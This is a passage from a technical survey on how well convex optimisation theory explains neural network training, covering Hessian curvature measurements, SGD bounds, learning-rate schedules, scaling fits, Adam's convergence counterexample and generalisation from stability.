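Meterez and colleagues tested for both kinds of limit with their Gauss-Newton quadratic. Starting from each of several checkpoints, they multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors between a quarter and four, and ran each combination on ten shuffles of the data. Training was within a factor of two of instability at all three batch sizes (1, 64 and 1,024). The ratio of learning rate to batch size set the limit at 1 and 64, and the learning rate alone set it at 1,024. They had to remove the 1% of sequences with the largest curvature, because otherwise a single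 spike made nearly every run diverge.

This conflicts with the finding that the edge disappears at small batch sizes. Meterez and colleagues attribute the difference to simulation length. Slow growth caused by batch noise takes time to show, and 50 steps at batch size 256 cover 13 million tokens, while their own tests cover 300 million. Cai and colleagues simulate at most 50 steps, so the objection applies to their small-batch result.

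### Two conflicting measurements of negative curvature

Both groups measured negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, but of very different magnitudes. Cai and colleagues found that the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the magnitude of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found the two about equal in magnitude at batch size 64 and the negative one significantly larger at 1,024, although their large-batch setup resembles that of Cai and colleagues. They also found negative eigenvalues in the raw Hessian.

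The matrices are almost the same, since the weight decay of 0.1 that Cai and colleagues add to every eigenvalue is negligible next to eigenvalues in the hundreds. The data behind the averages differ more. Meterez and colleagues averaged over a fixed set of 10 million tokens, about 10,000 sequences, and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on it. They checked that 100 million tokens gave much the same spectrum, but the comparison they plot is for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the fixed sample may still have exaggerated the negative end of the spectrum.

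Cai and colleagues drew a fresh batch at every step of a power iteration, so that the estimate approaches the average over the whole data distribution. At one checkpoint, ten separate batches gave nearly the same direction of largest curvature, but their directions of most negative curvature were nearly perpendicular to one another. Much of the negative curvature measured on a single batch is therefore specific to that batch, which is a good reason to use fresh ones.

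Rarely used weights could account for much of the remaining gap. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a weight that almost never receives a gradient gets a very small divisor, and its preconditioned curvature can become very large. Meterez and colleagues traced their extreme eigenvalues to one layer in the feed-forward blocks and suspect that neurons that are almost never active cause them. Cai and colleagues filtered out sequences with rare tokens to avoid this kind of distortion. They also started their power iteration from the optimiser's momentum, which is small for the weights of nearly inactive neurons, so 50 to 100 steps could miss those directions. Neither group applied its method to the other's checkpoints, so these explanations remain untested.

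The dispute is only about the size of the negative eigenvalues. Adam's divisors are positive, and rescaling a symmetric matrix by positive factors doesn't change how many of its eigenvalues are negative, so the preconditioned Hessian has as many negative eigenvalues as the ordinary one. If it has any at a checkpoint, the loss on those data is not convex on any ball around that checkpoint.

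## Convex theory's rates, schedules and optimisers in practice

Convex theory can be used to choose a learning rate, decide how to lower it during training and predict how fast the loss should fall. These methods and predictions can be tested on neural networks even though the theory's assumptions fail there. Any that work are useful whatever the shape of the loss surface, but their success is only indirect evidence about that shape.

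### A bound for stochastic gradient descent

Let $w^*$ be a minimiser at distance $D$ from the starting weights. Let $g_t$ be the gradient on the batch drawn at step $t$, and suppose that its expected squared length is never more than $G^2$. The expansion of the squared distance to $w^*$ that gave the earlier bound for gradient descent also works for SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$. Neither $w_t$ nor $w^*$ depends on the batch drawn at step $t$, so averaging over the batch puts the full gradient in the middle term:

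$$\mathbb E\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2\le\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2-2\eta\langle\nabla L(w_t),w_t-w^*\rangle+\eta^2G^2$$

Convexity enters in the next line and nowhere else:

$$\langle\nabla L(w_t),w_t-w^*\rangle\ \ge\ L(w_t)-L^*\qquad\text{(convexity)}$$

Substituting this and adding up $T$ steps as before gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,L(w_t)\ \le\ L^*+\frac{D^2}{2T\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

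The term with $D$ comes from starting far from the minimum, and it shrinks with longer steps or more of them. The term with $G$ comes from noise and overshooting, and it grows with the learning rate. Their sum is smallest at $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, where the bound becomes $L^*+DG/\sqrt T$. This bound applies to the average loss over the run. Convexity also implies that the loss at the averaged weights is at most the average of the losses, so the bound holds for the single network with those weights.

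With $D=10$, $G=2$ and $T=10{,}000$, the best learning rate is $10/(2\times100)=0.05$. Each of the bound's two terms is then 0.1, so the excess loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.2. Doubling or halving the learning rate raises the bound to 0.25, and a rate ten times too high raises it to 1.01. For a run four times as long, the best learning rate is half as large and the bound is 0.1.

This rule does not depend on the sharpness, so it differs from the advice to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. The rule comes from theory that assumes bounded gradients and allows the loss to have kinks.

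### The last weights and linear decay

Practitioners usually keep the last weights of a run rather than the average. With a constant learning rate, the bound for the last weights is worse by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$. In the example, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.66.

Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved that lowering the learning rate in a straight line removes this factor. With

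$$\eta_t=\frac{D}{G\sqrt T}\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)$$

the last weights satisfy $\mathbb E\,L(w_T)-L^*\le DG/\sqrt T$, which is the best possible worst-case guarantee for this class of convex problems. Linear decay works because it imitates averaging. The gradient from step $t$ affects only the $T-t$ points that come after it, so its weight in the average of all the points is about $1-t/T$. Linear decay gives it the same weight in the final point.

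They compared schedules on ten deep learning problems, tuning the learning rate separately for each schedule. The table shows five of these problems, with test error in per cent for the image classifiers and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for the other two. Lower is better for both measures.

| Problem | Constant | $1/\sqrt t$ | $1/t$ | Cosine | Linear | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
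| CIFAR-10, residual network | 8.04 | 6.37 | 5.42 | 4.27 | 4.35 | Fails |
| ImageNet, residual network | 33.00 | 28.35 | 26.48 | 23.10 | 23.11 | 23.12 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 30.11 | 28.53 | 28.36 | 24.56 | 24.82 | 25.53 |
| German–English translation | 8.07 | 7.52 | 7.62 | 7.17 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| GPT-style model, 162 million weights | 20.20 | 19.48 | 18.99 | 18.65 | 18.60 | 18.29 |

The first three schedules also come from convex theory, under other assumptions or for averaged weights, and they did clearly worse. So the benchmark supports one branch of convex theory, the analysis of the final weights. Linear decay matched or beat the cosine schedule, the usual choice for large models, on every problem except the vision transformer, though mostly by small margins.

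The refined schedule uses the gradient lengths recorded in an earlier run. The bound is smallest when each step's weight is proportional to $1/\lVert g_t\rVert^2$, and the resulting schedules rise at the start and fall at the end, much like the warm-up and decay that practitioners had found by trial and error. The refined schedule beat linear decay on five of the ten problems. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks classified every training image correctly and the gradients shrank towards zero, so the formula gave ever larger steps near the end and training diverged. The derivation treats the recorded gradient lengths as fixed, but large steps change them.

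Defazio and colleagues also point out that a similar guarantee for the last weights is provably impossible for general non-convex losses. Real networks must therefore have some favourable structure that non-convex losses in general lack, though it need not be convexity.

### The drop in the loss during decay

Many language models now train with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls to zero. The loss drops suddenly once the rate starts to fall. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) evaluated the bound of Defazio and colleagues at every step of such a schedule, with $D=G=1$, and found the same drop. The bound's curves looked much like the validation loss of a 210-million-weight language model, for both this schedule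 and the cosine schedule.

For example, the gradient of the convex function $|w|$ always has length 1, so gradient descent with step $\eta$ ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, between some point $w$ and $w-\eta$. The average loss is then exactly $\eta/2$, which is the term $\eta G^2/2$ in the bound with $G=1$. More steps at the same learning rate do not reduce this loss, but a lower rate reduces it at once. Schaipp and colleagues saw such a drop in the actual loss on a convex problem with two variables. In the bound, the drop is clear only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero, and batch noise keeps them from shrinking that way in most language model training.

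Curves with the same shape are fairly weak evidence, since many formulas have a term that grows with the learning rate. A better test is to predict something before measuring it. If $G$ is the same at every step, $D$ and $G$ only scale the best learning rate, so they cancel in the ratio between two schedules' best rates and leave no constants to fit. The theory predicts that the best learning rate for a full linear decay is about $e^{0.7}\approx2$ times that for a schedule that decays only over the last 20% of the run. In a sweep with a 124-million-weight model, Schaipp and colleagues found almost exactly this ratio. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with 20% decay.

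Schaipp and colleagues also used the theory to extend a finished run. To double a 50,000-step run, they cut the learning rate after step 40,000 to 52.5% of its previous value. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the rate unchanged, a gain that would otherwise have taken roughly 6% more training. They trained the models with AdamW, but the theorem covers only SGD. They say they have no explanation for why a theory of convex problems matches these runs so closely.

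### Training without a schedule or a learning rate

Decay requires knowing the length of the run in advance. In 2024, Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced schedule-free training, which avoids this by returning to the averaging that decay imitates. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the AdamW version as using three sets of weights: the optimiser updates the base weights $z$, $x$ is a running average of $z$, and the method computes the gradient at a point $y$ between the two. The user evaluates $x$, which should be good at any point in training. The method needs no more memory than AdamW because a program can store $y$ and $z$ and reconstruct $x$ from them, as *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) explains.

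Schedule-free AdamW won the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, a benchmark for training algorithms. It still needs some tuning. In language model pretraining, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that it worked best with a longer warm-up than other methods and was sensitive to its averaging settings.

A related group of methods aims to avoid tuning the learning rate. The formula $D/(G\sqrt T)$ would give the rate directly, but $D$ is unknown before training. AdaGrad, an optimiser from 2011, replaces $G\sqrt T$ with an estimate built up from past gradients. DoG ("distance over gradients") also replaces $D$ with the largest distance the weights have moved from their starting point so far, while Prodigy computes a lower bound on $D$ that is valid for convex losses.

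Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested such methods on eight AlgoPerf tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. With the published default settings, only one method reached a target, and only on one task. They then searched 200 combinations of the remaining settings, such as weight decay and momentum, for one that worked well across all tasks. With this tuning, Prodigy and another method, Mechanic, reached four or five targets. Neither was clearly better than AdamW or its close relative NadamW after an equally large search that included the learning rate.

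Both methods also used a decay schedule, so the length of the run still has to be known in advance. The convex formula can therefore produce a competitive optimiser, but it saved no tuning effort in this test. The settings were tuned and scored on the same tasks, so none has been tested on new ones.

### The bound as a fitted formula

Bu and colleagues go from advice to prediction. For any sequence of learning rates, the convex bound on the loss at step $t$ has the form

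$$\tilde L+\frac{\tilde D^2}{2\sum_{s\le t}\eta_s}+\frac{\tilde G^2}{2}\Big(\eta_t+\sum_{s<t}\frac{\eta_s^2}{\sum_{k=s+1}^{t}\eta_k}\Big)$$

They treated $\tilde L$, $\tilde D$ and $\tilde G$ as free constants, fitted them to the first half of a run and predicted the second half. The tests covered a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a 124-million-weight GPT-2, with SGD, AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that processes each weight matrix as a whole. The fits explained at least 95% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.95$). The formula also tracked the loss as it rose and fell under a cyclic learning rate.

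The formula simplifies for the end of a run. If the schedule decays suitably and its peak is $\eta_{\text{ref}}/\sqrt T$, the final loss should be

$$L(w_T)\approx\tilde L+\frac{\tilde Q}{\sqrt T}$$

for any choice of $\eta_{\text{ref}}$, with $\tilde Q$ depending on that choice. Bu and colleagues tested this in 240 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps, with six values of $\eta_{\text{ref}}$ and models of up to 7 billion weights. The points fell close to a straight line in $1/\sqrt T$ from about 2,500 steps onwards, and lines from shorter runs extrapolated to runs about 80 times as long. The best $\eta_{\text{ref}}$ for the 100-million-weight model also served for the 7-billion one, which is the 70-fold extrapolation in model size. That result concerns mainly the learning rate, because the formula leaves open how $\tilde L$ and $\tilde Q$ depend on the size of the model.

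They also refitted the runs behind Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and training data. For each of 38 model sizes from 74 million to 12.6 billion weights, they fitted the loss as a straight line in $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $R^2$ was at least 0.978. The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because a line has two constants and nine of the model sizes had only three training lengths. Some of the fitted constants are also implausible. $\tilde L$ represents the loss after unlimited training, so it should fall as models grow, but it rises from 2.023 to 2.046 to 2.053 across the three largest models, and a 3-billion-weight model has a lower value than any of them.

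Bu and colleagues concede that the constants $\tilde D$ and $\tilde G$ are no longer a distance and a gradient bound. The approach also fails to predict test loss once a network overfits badly. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 820 epochs, only the training loss kept following the $1/\sqrt T$ line.

### Does a good fit show convexity?

A fit with free constants cannot test convexity. A loss above the bound calculated with the true $D$ and $G$ would prove that some assumption is false, but fitted constants are chosen to match the observed losses, so the fit supports only a claim about the shape of the loss curve.

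Non-convex losses can produce the same shape. Suppose a loss is $\beta$-smooth and the batch gradients have variance $\sigma^2$. For learning rates up to $1/\beta$, adding up the one-step bound for smooth losses gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2(L(w_0)-L^*)}{T\eta}+\eta\beta\sigma^2$$

If the loss also satisfies the PL condition, dividing the inequality by $2\mu$ bounds the average excess loss. This bound again has one term proportional to $1/(T\eta)$ and one proportional to $\eta$. Minimising it over $\eta$ gives a learning rate and a bound on the excess loss that both fall like $1/\sqrt T$. The derivation does not use convexity.

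Tran and colleagues found that the convexity inequality used in the proof failed along GPT-2 training runs, yet the fitted formula describes GPT-2 well. This suggests that the formula can work for reasons other than the inequality it was derived from. The comparison is not exact, because Tran and colleagues tested only one reference point and used a different text collection from the group that fitted the formula.

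### How the best learning rate depends on training length

If $D$ and $G$ stay fixed, the bound implies that the best learning rate is proportional to $T^{-0.5}$. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured this exponent for language models in more than 250 runs. They kept the batch size and the AdamW settings fixed, trained on between 25 and 800 billion tokens, and found the best peak learning rate for each training length by fitting a parabola to the final losses.

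| Model size (weights) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 |
| 125 million | 0.65 |
| 350 million | 0.38 |
| 760 million | 0.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.32 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.42 |

None of these is 0.5. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also found 0.32, for a model with 208 million weights trained with a different optimiser. The difference matters when a short run is used to choose the learning rate for a long one. For a run 30 times as long, an exponent of 0.5 means dividing the rate by 5.5, while 0.32 means dividing it by 3.0 and 0.70 by 10.8.

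A wrong learning rate may raise the loss only modestly, which would make the convex rule usable even though its exponent is inaccurate. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the 7-billion-weight Llama-1 with a learning rate more than 2.5 times too high, and that this raised its loss by at most 0.027.

The smaller exponents could arise because $D$ grows with $T$. Cross-entropy often has no minimiser at a finite distance, so longer runs may approach points further away. If $D$ grew like $T^{0.18}$, the formula $D/(G\sqrt T)$ would give an exponent of 0.32. The larger exponents could come from curvature, because under strong convexity the best constant rate falls almost like $1/T$. Neither explanation has been tested, and together they would make convex theory compatible with nearly any exponent.

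The rate at which the loss falls is just as hard to determine. The Chinchilla study fitted the loss with one term for model size and one for the number of training tokens, and the token term falls with an exponent of about 0.28. A later reanalysis of the same runs found about 0.37, while the convex formula requires 0.5. A high $R^2$ is not enough to show which exponent is right. The curve $T^{-0.28}$, sampled at $T=1,2,4,8$ and 16, fits a straight line in $1/\sqrt T$ with an $R^2$ of 0.993, but the line gives a limiting loss of 0.30 when the true limit is 0. An error in the exponent can be offset by an error in the limiting loss unless the runs cover a very wide range of lengths.

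*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed exponent of 0.5 for the final loss. It scales the model and the training data together, keeping the number of tokens per weight constant, and models the final loss as a power of the total compute with a fitted exponent. The convex bound gives the shape of the loss curve during training, and after rescaling, the curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve of that shape.

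Training runs of models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion weights predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5%. For a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 80 billion are active at a time, a fit to much smaller models and the large model's first three checkpoints predicted the loss at its remaining checkpoints to within 0.68%.

This success does not specifically support the convex learning-rate rule. *Universal scaling law* recommends scaling the learning rate and the weight decay by $1/\sqrt T$, but notes that the curves coincide as long as the product of learning rate, weight decay and training length stays fixed. In the existing runs it analyses, the Microsoft models used an exponent of 0.573 and a family of smaller models used 1, and the curves coincided in both cases.

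### Adam

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, also comes from convex theory. As Tran and colleagues recount, its forerunner AdaGrad came from taking a family of algorithms and choosing the one with the smallest convex bound. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam in 2014, gave a convergence proof for convex problems. Leaving out small corrections at the start of training, Adam updates each weight by

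$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in Adam's convergence proof and built a convex problem on which Adam fails. The problem has one weight between $-1$ and $1$, and linear losses whose slopes repeat in the order $3,-1,-1$. The average slope is $\frac13$, so the best weight is $-1$. With $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, the large gradient raises $v_t$, which reduces its own step, but $v_t$ falls quickly when the small gradients arrive. The three steps in each cycle settle at about $-1.05\eta$, $+0.76\eta$ and $+0.97\eta$. Adam therefore moves $0.68\eta$ the wrong way in every cycle and ends at $+1$, the worst possible weight.

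This value of $\beta_2$ is far from the usual 0.999. At 0.999, $v_t$ hardly changes within a cycle and Adam moves about $0.52\eta$ in the right direction. However, Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is some convex problem on which Adam fails. They proposed AMSGrad, a variant whose divisor never shrinks, which converges on convex problems.

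Practitioners mostly kept using Adam, and *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) describes Adam and AdamW as the dominant optimisers for deep networks. In 2022, Yushun Zhang and colleagues partly explained why Adam works in practice despite the counterexample. The counterexample's problem is chosen after Adam's settings are fixed, whereas practitioners tune the settings for a given problem. Zhang's group proved that, for a fixed smooth problem, convex or not, Adam gets close to a stationary point if $\beta_2$ is large enough. Convexity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for Adam to work.

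### Generalisation from stability

Convex theory also gives guarantees about performance on new data. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed in 2016 that SGD generalises if it is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the result. If no such replacement changes the loss on any example by more than ε, averaged over the randomness of SGD, then the expected gap between test and training loss is at most ε.

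To bound this change, run SGD twice with the same random order on two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in a single one. Most steps use the same example in both runs. If that example's loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth and the learning rate is at most $2/\beta$, such a step never moves the two runs further apart. With probability $1/n$ the step uses the differing example, and the runs separate by at most $2\eta_tG$, where $G$ bounds the gradients. The generalisation gap is therefore at most

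$$\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

For $G=1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.01, ten passes over the data give a bound of 0.2, regardless of the number of examples. Shorter training gives a smaller bound, which supports early stopping.

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by $1+\eta_t\beta$. With a constant learning rate this grows exponentially, so Hardt and colleagues let the rate fall like $c/t$. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

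$$\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}$$

With 50,000 examples, ten passes and $G=c=\beta=1$, the non-convex bound is 0.04, while the convex bound for the same learning rates is about 0.0005. With $\beta=10$ the non-convex bound rises to 3.6, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1, and the sharpness of real networks can reach the hundreds. The required schedule also works poorly in practice, since decay like $1/t$ did worse than linear decay on all ten problems that Defazio and colleagues tested.

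Later work replaces convexity with the PL condition. Zachary Charles and Dimitris Papailiopoulos did this in 2018 for algorithms that converge to global minimisers, and Yunwen Lei and Yiming Ying gave sharper versions in 2021. Their bounds are of order $1/(\mu n)$ plus the remaining optimisation error. Under interpolation the core of the argument is short. Suppose the weights $w$ fit every example except number $i$ exactly. The average loss over all $n$ examples is then $\ell_i(w)/n$ and its gradient is $\nabla\ell_i(w)/n$, so the PL condition gives

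$$\ell_i(w)\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(w)\rVert^2}{2\mu n}\ \le\ \frac{G^2}{2\mu n}$$

Example $i$ played no part in choosing $w$, so $\ell_i(w)$ is a test loss. The argument works for any minimiser that training may reach.

The guarantee improves with more data only if $\mu$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. For an average of squared losses, the PL constant from the tangent kernel is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue divided by $n$, and this $n$ cancels the one in the guarantee. The smallest eigenvalue cannot grow to compensate, because it is at most the squared length of the output's gradient on any one example. So the PL constant used to prove fast training for wide networks gives no useful test guarantee by this route. This is consistent with the same proofs also covering random labels.
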